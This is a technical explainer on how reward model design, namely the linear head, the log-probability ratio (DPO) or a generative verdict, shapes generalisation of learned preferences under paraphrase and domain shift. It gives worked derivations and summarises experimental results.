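# How Reward Model Design Affects the Generalisation of Learned Preferences

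## What a reward model learns and the shifts it meets

A reward model scores a language model's response to a prompt, and the score should reflect how good the response is. Developers make one by training an existing language model on comparisons, in which a person or another model has picked the better of two responses to the same prompt. They then rely on its scores for responses that nobody has compared. Several designs can fit the same comparisons equally well and still rank new responses differently, because the architecture, the starting model and the training loss each favour some ways of fitting the data over others.

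### From text to a score

A language model handles text as tokens, which are often words or parts of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. A neural network first turns the text into a vector, typically of a few thousand numbers, called the hidden representation. The unembedding matrix has one row per token in the vocabulary, and the inner product of a token's row with the hidden representation is that token's raw score. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by the sum of the results. The probability of a whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each computed from the prompt and the tokens before it.

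A reward model is trained on preference pairs, each with a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response. In *Lecture 1* of his course on training language models from human feedback, Lambert gives a pair whose prompt asks for one sentence on why the sky is blue. The chosen response explains that the atmosphere scatters short, blue wavelengths more than long ones. The rejected response mentions light, the atmosphere "and stuff", and attributes it all to physics.

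In reinforcement learning, developers use the resulting scores to improve a language model, called the policy. They sample responses from the policy, score them, and update it to make high-scoring responses more likely, usually with a penalty for drifting far from the starting model. In best-of-n selection, they leave the policy unchanged, draw n responses to a prompt and keep the one with the highest reward. They also use reward models to label new preference pairs and filter training data. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) groups these uses by stage into choosing outputs, building data and training the policy online.

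Most of these uses expose the reward model to responses unlike its training pairs. Best-of-n selects the highest-scoring response, so one badly overrated response among sixteen is enough to spoil the choice. Reinforcement learning has a stronger effect, because each update moves the policy towards whatever scores well, including responses the reward model overrates.

### The Bradley-Terry loss

The usual training loss comes from a model of paired comparisons that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Write r(x, y) for the reward of response y to prompt x, y⁺ for the chosen response and y⁻ for the rejected one. The model gives the probability that the chosen response wins as

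P(y⁺ beats y⁻) = σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ),

and the loss on the pair is minus the natural logarithm of that probability.

Suppose the chosen response has reward 1.0 and the rejected one 0.0. The difference is 1.0, the preference probability is σ(1.0) = 0.73, and the loss is −ln 0.73 = 0.31. If the two rewards are swapped, the probability falls to 0.27 and the loss rises to 1.31. If the chosen response's reward is higher by 3.0, the loss is 0.05. The loss never reaches zero, so training keeps pushing the rewards apart even after the model ranks every pair correctly.

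Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping or Herding?* that adding a constant to all the rewards for a prompt does not change the loss, even if the constant differs between prompts. For example, rewards of 101 and 100 give the same loss as rewards of 1 and 0. A response that scores 5 on one prompt is therefore not necessarily better than one that scores 3 on another.

Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, spell out what the formula assumes about the people who compare responses. Every response has a fixed true utility. Each annotator adds a personal bias to it and picks whichever response then comes out higher, and the difference between the biases on two responses follows a logistic distribution. (A Gaussian distribution would give a slightly different curve, the older Thurstone model.)

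They also point out that the data are sparse. When researchers rank chatbots with the same formula, each chatbot is a player in a tournament. One such ranking covered 130 models with more than 1.7 million comparisons, which is plenty for estimating a separate score for each model. In reward modelling the players are responses, and a typical response appears in only one comparison. N responses therefore give N/2 comparisons, but estimating N separate scores takes on the order of N log N. Separate scores also wouldn't cover new responses, so the reward has to be a function of features of the text, which the language model supplies. Any score for a new response is an extrapolation, and its quality depends on the function and the features as well as on the comparisons.

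### Three ways to compute the reward

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, define the three types that matter most here.

- An explicit reward model replaces the unembedding matrix with a single vector u, the linear head, and takes its inner product with the hidden representation h of the whole prompt and response: r(x, y) = ⟨u, h(x, y)⟩.
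- An implicit reward model compares the probability π(y | x) that the trained language model gives the response with the probability under a fixed reference model, normally the model before training: r(x, y) = β ln [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)], where β is a positive constant.
- A generative reward model receives the prompt and response together with a question such as whether the answer is correct, and its reward is the probability of the token Yes: r(x, y) = π(Yes | question about x and y). Other versions write out a critique first, or give a verdict in words from which a program extracts a score.

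Putting the implicit reward into the Bradley-Terry loss gives direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular way to train a language model on preference pairs without building a separate reward model. The trained model is both a policy and a reward model. If β = 0.1, a reward of 1.0 means that training has multiplied the probability of the response by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. For a forty-token response, that is a factor of roughly 1.28 per token.

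An explicit and an implicit reward model can share the same data, loss and starting model, and differ only in the last step of computing the reward. This step matters because the explicit model's linear head depends on a response only through its hidden representation, while the implicit model's log-probability also depends directly on which tokens the response contains.

Terminology varies between papers. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) divides reward models into discriminative models, which have a linear head, and generative models. Liu and colleagues also count implicit reward models as discriminative.

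### Implicit bias

Implicit bias is the tendency of a training setup to reach a particular solution among the many that fit the data. The term is unrelated to social prejudice here.

Suppose that in every training pair the chosen response is correct and long, and the rejected response is wrong and short. Let the reward be a × correctness + b × length, where each feature is 1 or 0. The reward difference on every training pair is a + b, so the loss depends only on that sum. A model that has learned only correctness (a = 2, b = 0), one that has learned only length (a = 0, b = 2), and an even mixture (a = b = 1) all rank every training pair correctly, with a loss of 0.13. On a new pair where the correct response is short and the wrong one is long, the difference is a − b, so the first model ranks the pair correctly, the second ranks it incorrectly, and the mixture gives a tie.

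The training procedure favours one of the three, although the data do not. Gradient descent from a = b = 0 raises both weights at the same rate and ends at the mixture. If the training preferences stay the same but the starting model's hidden representation marks length twice as strongly, a long response has the value 2 on that feature and b grows twice as fast as a. The difference on the new pair is then a − 2b = −3a, so the long wrong response gets the higher reward.

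Length is a realistic choice for the example because preference models give disproportionately high scores to verbose and list-formatted responses. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) links this pattern to features of the training data.

Eisenstein and colleagues found the same indeterminacy in real reward models. They pretrained five copies of the language model T5 at each of three sizes, varying only the random seed, and then trained five reward models from each copy for each task, giving 25 per task and size. On unseen pairs of summaries of Reddit posts, the 25 reward models of the largest size ranked 71.4% correctly on average, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 points. Yet when two reward models from different pretraining runs scored the same sixteen sampled summaries, their top-scoring summaries differed more than half the time.

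Some of that disagreement may be harmless, because two good reward models can rank sixteen similar summaries differently. But reward models from other pretraining runs also gave the chosen summaries clearly lower rewards than did models from the same run as the one that chose them. Part of the summaries' high scores came from quirks of that pretraining run, which accuracy on ordinary test pairs had not revealed.

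A newer experiment gives weaker evidence for the same conclusion. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) describes ten reward heads trained on the same data and attached to one shared two-billion-parameter model, Gemma-2B-IT. The variance of the ten rewards for a single chosen response averaged more than 4, and constant offsets between the heads did not explain it. Differences in scale could explain some of it, though, and multiplying all of a model's rewards by a positive number doesn't change how it ranks responses.

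### Ranking accuracy and three test conditions

Researchers usually measure generalisation by ranking accuracy, the share of unseen preference pairs in which the chosen response gets the higher reward, with a tie counting as half. A model that ranks three pairs correctly and ties on a fourth scores 3.5 out of 4, or 0.875. Guessing gives 0.5 on average. An implicit reward model also scores 0.5 before training, because it is identical to its reference model, so every reward is ln 1 = 0 and every pair is a tie.

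Ranking accuracy measures only whether a reward model puts responses in the right order. As Sun and colleagues argue, this is enough for picking the best of several responses to one prompt, because any transformation of the true reward that preserves the order picks the same response. But reinforcement learning also depends on the reward margin, the difference between the rewards of two responses to one prompt, which ranking accuracy does not measure.

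An accuracy figure means little unless we know how the test pairs relate to the training pairs. Three conditions recur in the literature. The table shows a shortened version of the sky pair under each condition, for a reward model trained on general chat.

| Condition | Prompt | Chosen response | Rejected response |
|---|---|---|---|
| In distribution | Why is the sky blue? | Air scatters blue light more than red light. | Light does stuff in the air, it's just physics. |
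| Token-level shift | Why is the sky blue? | Molecules overhead deflect short wavelengths most strongly. | Sunbeams and atmosphere mix somehow, that's science. |
| Domain shift | Write a Python function that returns the largest number in a list. | A function that returns the maximum. | A function that returns the first element. |

In distribution, the test pair is new but comes from the same source as the training pairs. Under a token-level shift, the responses use different words but mean much the same as before. Under a domain shift, the task changes, and only general distinctions can carry over, such as whether an answer does what was asked.

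Razin and colleagues trained on 2,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a dataset of chat preferences, and held out 200 for the in-distribution test. For the token-level shift, they had GPT-4.1 paraphrase the responses in the held-out pairs with as little shared wording as possible, and also translate them into French and Spanish. For the domain shift, they used mathematics and code pairs from two other datasets, RewardBench and RewardMATH. They read 40 of the paraphrases and found that 39 kept the meaning. The exception was a response to the kind of prompt that has one right answer, such as the name of a country, which leaves little room for rewording.

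The boundaries between these conditions are a matter of judgement. The mathematics part of RewardBench is a domain shift for a reward model trained on chat pairs, but Razin and colleagues classed the same test pairs as a token-level shift in a second experiment, where they trained on RewardMATH. They also regard their in-distribution chat test as closer to a token-level shift than to a domain shift, because unseen chat responses resemble the training responses more in meaning than in wording. Translation could reasonably count as either kind of shift.

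Other shifts don't fit the scheme well. Liu and colleagues report that reward models for reasoning can also lose accuracy when problems get harder or solutions have a different format. During reinforcement learning, a policy's responses may stay on the same task and use familiar words, but still be unusual in the ways that the reward model scores too highly.

### The choices a builder makes

Someone who sets out to build a reward model meets the design choices in roughly this order.

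1. How to compute the reward: with a linear head, a log-probability ratio or a written verdict.
2. Which language model to start from. Its hidden representations determine which features are easy to learn, and *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) traces differences in the values that reward models favour back to the base model.
3. Which loss to minimise. Bradley-Terry is the default, but an ordinary classifier that labels responses as good or bad can also produce a usable ranking.
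4. What to do about surface features, such as length, format or wording, that go with preference in the data without being the reason for it.
5. Which tests to run before a policy trains against the scores, and on which kinds of shift.

Some of these choices determine others. A developer who picks the log-probability ratio and trains with DPO also makes the starting model the reference and gets a reward model that can write responses.

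## How a score head and a log-probability reward learn differently

A developer who has trained a chat model with DPO can reuse it as an implicit reward model, or train an explicit one on the same preference pairs. Both models can fit the pairs perfectly, but they differ in how training on each pair changes the rewards they give to responses worded differently.

Razin and colleagues study this difference by working out how much a single gradient descent step on one preference pair changes the reward of an unseen response. To keep the algebra readable, they hold the hidden representations fixed, so that only the last layer learns. That layer is the linear head u in the explicit model and the unembedding matrix U in the implicit model. The simplification has some basis in practice, since earlier reward models had performed competitively with everything below the head frozen, but the experiments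 in the same paper train every parameter.

### One step on a linear head

Let the training pair have prompt x, chosen response y⁺ and rejected response y⁻, and let z be an unseen response to a prompt x′. The explicit reward is an inner product with u, so its gradient with respect to u is simply the hidden representation. Under the Bradley-Terry loss, a step with learning rate η changes the head to

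u + η g [h(x, y⁺) − h(x, y⁻)], where g = σ(r(x, y⁻) − r(x, y⁺)).

The factor g is the probability that the model currently gives to the wrong order. It equals 0.5 when the two rewards are equal and shrinks towards zero as training separates them. Taking the inner product of the new head with h(x′, z) and subtracting the old reward leaves

change in r(x′, z) = η g ⟨h(x′, z), h(x, y⁺) − h(x, y⁻)⟩.

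The unseen response gains reward if its representation aligns better with the chosen response than with the rejected one. (A pair whose representations lie far apart also moves the head further, which matters for the choice of loss.)

The formula contains no tokens, so a training step can raise the rewards of two responses by similar amounts even if they share no words. This happens with "Air scatters blue light" and "Molecules deflect short wavelengths" if the network gives them similar representations. If the network represents two responses as similar because both are long or both are polite, raising the reward of one also raises the reward of the other.

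### One step on a log-probability

The implicit reward is a sum of log-probability ratios, one for each token, so the step has to be worked out token by token. Consider a token v that follows some context c, meaning the prompt and the part of the response before v. The gradient of ln π(v | c) with respect to U is

(e_v − π(· | c)) h(c)ᵀ,

where e_v is a vector with a 1 in the place of v and 0 everywhere else, and π(· | c) is the vector of next-token probabilities. A step that makes v more likely moves the row of v towards h(c), by an amount proportional to 1 − π(v | c). It moves the row of every other token w away from h(c), by an amount proportional to π(w | c). The tokens that were the likeliest alternatives to v therefore lose the most, and in a good language model those include its synonyms.

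The effect on the unseen response is the inner product of two such gradients, one for z and one for the training pair. Every position k in z interacts with every position l in a training response y. Each interaction contributes the inner product of the two contexts' hidden representations, multiplied by the coefficient

ρ(k, l) = 1[z_k = y_l] − π(z_k | x, y_<l) − π(y_l | x′, z_<k) + Σ_v π(v | x′, z_<k) π(v | x, y_<l).

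Here y_<l stands for the tokens of y before position l. The first term is 1 if the two tokens are the same and 0 otherwise. The next two are the probabilities of each token in the other's context, and the last sum, over the whole vocabulary, measures how far the two contexts predict the same tokens. Adding everything up gives

change in r(x′, z) ≈ η g β² [S(y⁺) − S(y⁻)], where S(y) = Σ_k Σ_l ρ(k, l) ⟨h(x′, z_<k), h(x, y_<l)⟩.

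One factor of β comes from the loss and the other from the reward. The formula omits terms of order η² because log-probabilities, unlike the explicit reward, are not linear in the parameters.

The coefficient can lie anywhere between −2 and 2, and its sign decides whether similarity helps or hurts. Take two words that are interchangeable in an explanation of the blue sky, "scatters" and "deflects", and suppose each has probability 0.5 in both contexts. If the training response has "scatters" and the unseen response has "deflects", the coefficient is

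0 − 0.5 − 0.5 + (0.25 + 0.25) = −0.5.

If both responses have "scatters", it is

1 − 0.5 − 0.5 + (0.25 + 0.25) = +0.5.

When the contexts have similar representations, an unseen response gains reward if it shares a word with the chosen response and loses the same amount if it uses a synonym instead. The signs reverse for the rejected response, so using a synonym of one of its words raises the reward. Two words that could never replace each other have little effect either way, because the two negative terms vanish and only the overlap between the predictions remains.

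It is less clear how often the coefficients are negative in practice. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024), an earlier paper with Razin as first author, measured coefficients of the same form between training responses, for three language models and two preference datasets. On average, more than 69% were positive. That figure includes pairings of a response with itself, and it does not measure the size of the negative coefficients. For responses outside the training pair, the paper describes the typical signs as difficult to assess. The formula shows that an implicit reward can move the wrong way under rewording, but experiments are needed to find out how often it does.

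### An example with four words

Suppose the vocabulary is Yes, Sure, No and Nope, each with probability 0.25 after the prompt. In the training pair, Yes is the chosen response and No is the rejected one. Both η and β are 1, the prompt's hidden representation has length 1, and the explicit head starts at zero. Both models initially give Yes and No equal rewards, so g = 0.5.

In the implicit model, Yes and No both follow the same context, the prompt, so their effects on Sure are equal and opposite and cancel. Only the rows for Yes and No change, which raises the raw score of Yes by 0.5 and lowers that of No by the same amount. After the softmax, the probabilities are 0.387 for Yes, 0.143 for No, and 0.235 for each of the other two. The implicit reward is the log of each probability divided by 0.25.

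For the explicit model, suppose the hidden representations after the response are (1, 0) for Yes, (0.9, 0.1) for Sure, (0, 1) for No and (0.1, 0.9) for Nope. The representation of the chosen response, Yes, minus that of the rejected response, No, is (1, −1), so the head becomes (0.5, −0.5).

| Response | Role in training | Implicit reward | Explicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Chosen | 0.44 | 0.50 |
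| Sure | Unseen | −0.06 | 0.40 |
| No | Rejected | −0.56 | −0.50 |
| Nope | Unseen | −0.06 | −0.40 |

Both models have learned the training pair with a margin of 1.0. The explicit model also ranks Sure above Nope, whereas the implicit model ties them. The small drop of 0.06 for both unseen words is one of the η² effects. Raising Yes by 0.5 adds more to the softmax denominator than lowering No by 0.5 removes, so the unseen words become slightly less probable.

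More training steps on the same pair would leave Sure and Nope tied under the implicit reward. They would widen the explicit margin between Sure and Nope, which stays at four fifths of the margin between Yes and No. The explicit head uses the hidden representation after the network has processed the word Sure, so it can use that word's similarity to Yes. The implicit reward for a one-word response uses only the representation of the prompt and the word's row in the unembedding matrix, and the row for Sure has not changed.

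### How a paraphrase can lose reward

With longer responses, the implicit model can do worse than tie. Extend the example by one word, so that the chosen response is "Yes, absolutely" and the rejected one "No, never". The unseen responses are "Sure, definitely" and "Nope, impossible". Ignore the commas. Suppose the hidden representation after Yes is the same unit vector as after Sure, and that "absolutely" and "definitely" each have probability 0.5 there. After No and Nope it is a different unit vector, with "never" and "impossible" at 0.5 each. The first words behave as before, and one step with the same settings gives these rewards:

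| Response | From the first word | From the second word | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, absolutely (chosen) | 0.44 | 0.22 | 0.66 |
| Sure, definitely | −0.06 | −0.28 | −0.34 |
| No, never (rejected) | −0.56 | −0.28 | −0.84 |
| Nope, impossible | −0.06 | 0.22 | 0.16 |

The model ranks the training pair correctly but the reworded pair the wrong way round. Making "absolutely" more likely after Yes makes "definitely" less likely there, and this decrease carries over to the context after Sure because the two contexts have the same representation. Making "never" less likely also makes "impossible" more likely. The good hidden representations make the ranking of the reworded pair worse here, because "definitely" would have kept its probability if the contexts after Yes and Sure had been unrelated.

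Real paraphrases usually share some words with the original, and those shared words push the reward in the right direction. Still, Razin and colleagues found implicit reward models that ranked paraphrased pairs in reverse. The mechanism does not depend on whether writing a good response is harder than recognising one, which is another common explanation for weak implicit rewards.

### A theorem about unseen tokens

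The tie between Sure and Nope is an instance of Theorem 2 in the same paper. The theorem assumes that the hidden representations stay fixed, every training response is one token long, and some setting of each model's last layer ranks all the training pairs correctly. It also requires the learning rate η to be below both 2/B² and 2/(B²β²), where B is the length of the longest hidden representation in the training set. In the four-word example, B and β are both 1, so the bound is 2, and the learning rate is below it.

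Now take any finite set of test pairs in which the chosen and rejected responses are single tokens that never occurred as responses in training. Under plain gradient descent:

- both models drive the training loss to zero and end up ranking every training pair correctly;
- the implicit model's ranking accuracy on the test pairs is exactly 0.5 at every step, whatever the hidden representations and the initial unembedding matrix;
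- after some finite number of steps, the explicit model ranks correctly at least those test pairs that the max-margin separator of the training data ranks correctly.

The proof treats each model as an ordinary logistic regression, since only the last layer learns. The explicit model's input for a pair is h(x, y⁺) − h(x, y⁻). The implicit model's input is a matrix, β(e_y⁺ − e_y⁻)h(x)ᵀ, with non-zero rows only for the two tokens of the pair. Both problems are convex, and by assumption their data are separable, so gradient descent takes both losses to zero.

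The second part follows because a token that never occurs as a response has zero gradient at every step, so its row in U keeps its initial value. Two unseen responses to the same prompt share a softmax denominator, which cancels in the difference between their rewards. The difference then depends only on their two rows, which still match those of the reference model. It is therefore zero, so every test pair is a tie and counts half.

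The result applies only when both tokens are unseen. In the four-word example, the implicit model ranks Sure above No because training has pushed No down, and it ranks Yes above Nope because training has pushed Yes up. A developer who tests on responses that mix familiar and unfamiliar wording could therefore see accuracy well above 0.5 even if the model has learned nothing about the unfamiliar words.

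### The separator that the head approaches

Many heads rank all the training pairs correctly, and the explicit half of the theorem depends on which one gradient descent finds. The proof uses a result from Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), who proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that gradient descent on a logistic loss with separable data converges in direction to the max-margin separator from any starting point. For a reward model, this separator is the shortest vector u with ⟨u, h(x, y⁺) − h(x, y⁻)⟩ ≥ 1 for every training pair. The length of the head grows without limit, but ranking depends only on its direction.

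Once the head ranks every pair correctly, the loss is in its tail, where each pair's gradient shrinks exponentially with its reward margin. Late in training, nearly all of the gradient comes from the pairs with the smallest margins. The head therefore ends up as a weighted sum of those pairs' difference vectors, and pairs that are easy to rank don't affect its final direction.

A score head can rank new pairs differently early in training than it would in the limit. Suppose the hidden representation has two coordinates, quality and length, and there are two training pairs. In one, the chosen response is one unit better and equally long, a difference of (1, 0). In the other, it is two units better and two units longer, a difference of (2, 2). Starting from zero, the first gradient step points the head along the sum of these differences, (3, 2), which already ranks both training pairs correctly.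 On a new pair, where the better response is one unit better but two units shorter, the margin is proportional to 3 − 4 = −1, so the head ranks the pair incorrectly. In the limit, gradient descent approaches the direction of the max-margin separator, which is (1, 0), the shortest vector that gives both training pairs a margin of at least 1. This separator ignores length and ranks the new pair correctly.

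Convergence to the max-margin direction is slow. Soudry and colleagues show that, for almost all datasets, the distance to it shrinks like 1/log t after t steps, whereas the loss falls like 1/t. In their example image classifier, the validation error fell from 12.4% after 50 epochs to 8.9% after 4,000, long after the training loss had become tiny. Meanwhile, the validation loss more than doubled, from 0.52 to 1.18, because the weights kept growing and the model assigned higher probabilities to its remaining wrong answers. Developers often fine-tune language models for only a few epochs, as Im and Li (2024) point out in *On the Generalization of Preference Learning with DPO*. A real reward model may therefore stop far from the separator in the theorem, and the theorem doesn't specify how many steps are enough.

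The choice of optimiser also affects which separator training finds. Adam, the standard optimiser in deep learning, rescales the step for each parameter according to its recent gradients. *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data* (2024) proves that Adam, when it computes each step from the whole training set, converges to the separator with the largest ℓ∞-margin. This separator minimises the size of the largest weight, whereas the usual one minimises the sum of the squared weights.

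With a single training pair whose difference is (2, 1), gradient descent points the head along (2, 1) and Adam eventually points it along (1, 1). A new pair with difference (1, −1.5) gets a positive margin from the head trained with gradient descent and a negative margin from the one trained with Adam. Adam's solution can also depend on batch size. *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (2025) shows that Adam with one example per step can depart from the ℓ∞ solution, and constructs datasets on which it reaches the same separator as gradient descent.

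These results make Theorem 2's claim about explicit reward models less reliable as a description of practice. Its claim about implicit reward models still holds under Adam, at least without weight decay, because Adam also doesn't change a parameter whose gradient is always zero.

However, no optimiser can make up for poor representations. If we swapped the vectors for Sure and Nope in the four-word example, the explicit model would give Sure −0.40 and Nope +0.40. Its accuracy on that pair would be 0, worse than the implicit model's tie. The theorem guarantees only what the max-margin separator can achieve, which depends on the starting model.

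Razin and colleagues checked this condition on simple statements of agreement and disagreement. The separator ranked every paraphrased pair correctly when it used representations from instruction-tuned models, and about 97% of pairs when it used those from base models. But agreement is easy to distinguish from disagreement, and a separator for subtle differences in factual accuracy might do much worse.

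### Letting the hidden representations train

The most consequential assumption is that the hidden representations stay fixed. *Unintentional Unalignment* analyses DPO without this assumption and shows what an analysis with fixed representations misses. It treats each hidden representation, like the unembedding matrix, as a parameter that training can change directly. This is also a simplification, since the representations of different texts in a real network depend on shared weights, but it lets the prompt's representation change in response to the training pair.

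In the four-word example, the prompt's representation would then move towards the row for Yes and away from the row for No. That changes the scores of all four words. For an unseen token z, the rate of change of its log-probability is proportional to

⟨U_z, U_Yes − U_No⟩ + a term that is the same for every unseen token.

Sure and Nope no longer have to tie. If the unembedding row for Sure is closer to the row for Yes than to the row for No, and the reverse is true for Nope, the implicit model learns to rank them correctly. Unembedding rows tend to encode meaning, so the implicit model can generalise in a way that Theorem 2 rules out by assumption.

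*Unintentional Unalignment* also shows that the route is unreliable, using OLMo-1B, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B trained with DPO on a single prompt with one-token responses. When the models were trained to prefer Yes to No, the tokens that gained the most probability were mainly other spellings of yes. When the two responses were close in meaning, the gains often went to tokens with the opposite meaning. For example, OLMo-1B, trained to prefer No to Never, shifted probability to Yes, and Llama-3-8B, trained to prefer Sure to Yes, shifted it to No, Never and Maybe.

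This follows from the formula. Subtracting the row for "Never" from the row for "No" removes much of the negation they share, and the remaining direction can favour almost anything. Preference pairs often contain two responses with nearly the same meaning, so the second case is not unusual.

In the same runs, the probability of the chosen token fell at some point during training, by between 0.21 and 0.96. For Llama-3-8B trained on Yes over No, it fell from 0.99 to 0.03. The loss still decreased because DPO rewards only the gap between the two responses, and the rejected token's probability fell by a larger factor. The paper proves that, with a frozen prompt representation and a single pair of one-token responses, the log-probability of the chosen token never decreases. The frozen analysis therefore rules out a drop that happens readily in real training, so the exact value of 0.5 in Theorem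 2 is not a reliable prediction for a fully trained model.

Razin and colleagues acknowledge the restriction and note that when all the parameters train, the formulas for both models keep their form but gain extra terms, which depend on the network's architecture and are hard to interpret. Their evidence that these terms don't undo the effect comes from experiments in which every parameter trains and responses have arbitrary length. The implicit models still perform worse on new wording. This is good evidence that implicit rewards depend more on the exact tokens, but weaker evidence that the coefficient ρ is the whole reason, because the experiments don't separate its effect from that of the extra terms.

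The restriction to one-token responses leaves out one effect that helps an implicit model generalise and one that hurts it. Two responses of forty tokens have 1,600 pairs of positions, and common words such as "the" and "is" will match in many of them even if the content words differ. Those matches let an implicit model generalise where the theorem predicts a tie. But longer responses also introduce the competition between synonyms that reversed the ranking in the two-word example.

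### New prompts with familiar responses

Im and Li prove that a model trained with DPO can generalise to new prompts when the responses are the ones from training. This seems to conflict with Theorem 2, which might suggest that implicit reward models hardly generalise at all. The two analyses assume similar conditions but differ in what is new at test time.

Their running example comes from a dataset of statements that express a personality trait or its opposite. The prompt asks whether the model would say a certain statement. If the trait is risk aversion, the preferred response is Yes for "I prefer to play it safe" and No for "I enjoy taking large risks". For one-token responses, they show that the influence of a training pair on the reward margin of a test pair is the product of two main factors. One is the inner product of the two prompts' hidden representations. The other, which they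 call preference sharing, is

(e_z⁺ − e_z⁻) · (e_y⁺ − e_y⁻),

where z⁺ and z⁻ are the chosen and rejected tokens of the test pair. It equals 2 if both pairs prefer Yes to No, −2 if one prefers Yes to No and the other No to Yes, and 0 if all four tokens differ. The same factor comes out of the coefficient ρ if one subtracts the change for z⁻ from the change for z⁺, since the probability terms cancel. The zero is the tie between Sure and Nope again.

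When the responses are familiar, the effect of a training step on another prompt depends on how similar the two prompts' representations are. Suppose the first coordinate of a representation stands for what all such prompts share and the second for the attitude to risk. A cautious statement is (0.6, 0.8) and a reckless one is (0.6, −0.8). One step on the cautious statement, with Yes preferred to No and the same settings as before, adds 2 × 0.5 × 1 = 1.0 to the margin of Yes over No for another cautious statement with the same representation. For the reckless statement, the inner product is 0.36 − 0.64 = −0.28, so the margin falls by 0.28 and the model now correctly prefers No.

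If the shared part were larger, with representations (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6), the inner product would be +0.28 and the model would wrongly learn to output Yes for both. It would need training pairs from the other side to correct this.

Im and Li build this picture into a theorem. They assume K traits, each with one cluster of prompts on either side and Q training examples per cluster. The traits point in orthogonal directions, the clusters are narrow, and each cluster has one fixed pair of responses. After a specified, finite amount of training, all the training pairs have positive margins with high probability, and the share of new prompts on which the model errs is at most

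2KQ² exp(−Q^¼ / 6).

The bound applies after a finite training time, which is an advantage over results about the limit of training. But it is very loose: even for a single trait, it drops below 1, and so becomes informative, only when each cluster has more than five billion examples. The paper's appendix gives a tighter version. The bound is useful because it indicates that generalisation gets easier with more examples per trait and harder with more traits or more overlap between them.

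Results on Llama-2-7B were consistent with the assumptions and the trend. The representations of statements about different traits had a large shared component and were nearly orthogonal once the researchers subtracted it. When they fine-tuned the whole model on 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 traits, the more traits they used, the more slowly reward margins grew, on both training statements and new ones.

Razin and colleagues argue that new responses are the more realistic test. That is clearly right for open-ended chat, where almost every response a policy writes is new. Im and Li's conditions come closer to holding in some narrower uses. If a developer only wants scores for a fixed set of answers, such as set phrases for refusing or complying, the reward model has to generalise over prompts only. Implicit and explicit reward models can both do this, because the hidden representations of the prompts encode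 the relevant distinction and the response tokens stay the same.

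## Measured accuracy under rewording and change of domain

Explicit reward models usually rank reworded responses more accurately than implicit ones trained on the same preference pairs from the same starting model, as the theory predicts. Results on new domains are mixed. In the largest matched test, implicit models trained on chat did clearly better than explicit ones on mathematics and code, and nobody has established why.

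### A first comparison across datasets

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) made an early systematic comparison of the two types of reward model in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*. They trained both types from each of three instruction-tuned models, Gemma-2B, Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B, with three random seeds.

They tested five out-of-distribution settings. In three of them, they trained on one preference dataset (UltraFeedback, HH-RLHF or Chatbot Arena) and tested on five others, which changed the prompts, the models that wrote the responses and the annotators all at once. The other two settings used only Gemma-2B, and each isolated a single change. To shift the responses, they kept UltraFeedback's prompts, generated new responses with two versions of Llama-3-8B and had GPT-4 pick the better ones. To shift the prompts, they trained on summaries of Reddit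 posts and tested on summaries of news articles.

The table gives ranking accuracy in per cent for the first three settings, averaged over the three training sets.

| Starting model | In distribution, explicit | In distribution, implicit | Other datasets, explicit | Other datasets, implicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 74.5 | 73.4 | 64.0 | 60.3 |
| Gemma-7B | 77.8 | 78.8 | 67.5 | 66.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 77.6 | 77.8 | 67.3 | 64.1 |

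The explicit model was more accurate than the implicit model in 52% of the in-distribution experiments, so neither type had an advantage there. On other datasets, the explicit model was more accurate in over 90% of experiments. Across all five settings, the implicit model's accuracy was 3 percentage points lower on average and 7 points lower at most.

With Gemma-2B, the implicit model was more accurate than the explicit model in only 4 of the 15 combinations of a training set and an unfamiliar test set, and never by more than 1.3 points. The explicit model's biggest lead was 5.0 points, on the chat dataset Nectar after training on HH-RLHF.

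A difference of a few points in a reward model's accuracy can affect the policy trained with it. Lin and colleagues had a Gemma-2B policy write eight responses to each of a set of new prompts, scored the responses with a reward model, and trained the policy with DPO on the highest- and lowest-scoring response to each prompt. Before the first round of this training, the policy won 10.1% of comparisons with GPT-4 on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following that corrects for response length. After two rounds, it won 13.9% with the explicit reward model and 11.1% with the implicit one.

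The comparison has two weaknesses. Lin and colleagues tuned each type separately and trained the explicit models for one epoch and the implicit models for two, at a lower learning rate, so the two types differ in more than their reward formula. Also, none of the five settings tests rewording alone, because a new response to a prompt usually differs from the old one in content as well as wording.

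### Agreement and disagreement in new words

Razin and colleagues tested the effect of wording alone with a much simpler task. They took prompts from the Persona dataset that ask a language model whether it agrees with a statement, and used 80 for training and 40 for testing. The chosen responses all express agreement, and the rejected ones disagreement. They wrote four versions of each by hand for training, and two paraphrases of each for testing. The table shows half of these responses. The others differ only in the final words, such as "sure" for "yes".

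| Wording | Chosen | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Training | "A truthful reply is yes" | "Considering the statement, I say no" |
| Training | "In my view, the answer is yes" | "My judgement: no" |
| Paraphrase | "My response would be certainly" | "I lean toward not really" |

Both types were trained from four starting models (Pythia-1B, Qwen-2.5-1.5B-Instruct, and the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.2-1B), again with three seeds. Both ranked every pair correctly in the original wording, on training and test prompts alike. On the paraphrases, the explicit models still had an accuracy of 1.0, while the implicit models had 0.022 on training prompts and 0.019 on test prompts. Other learning rates and values of β gave similar results.

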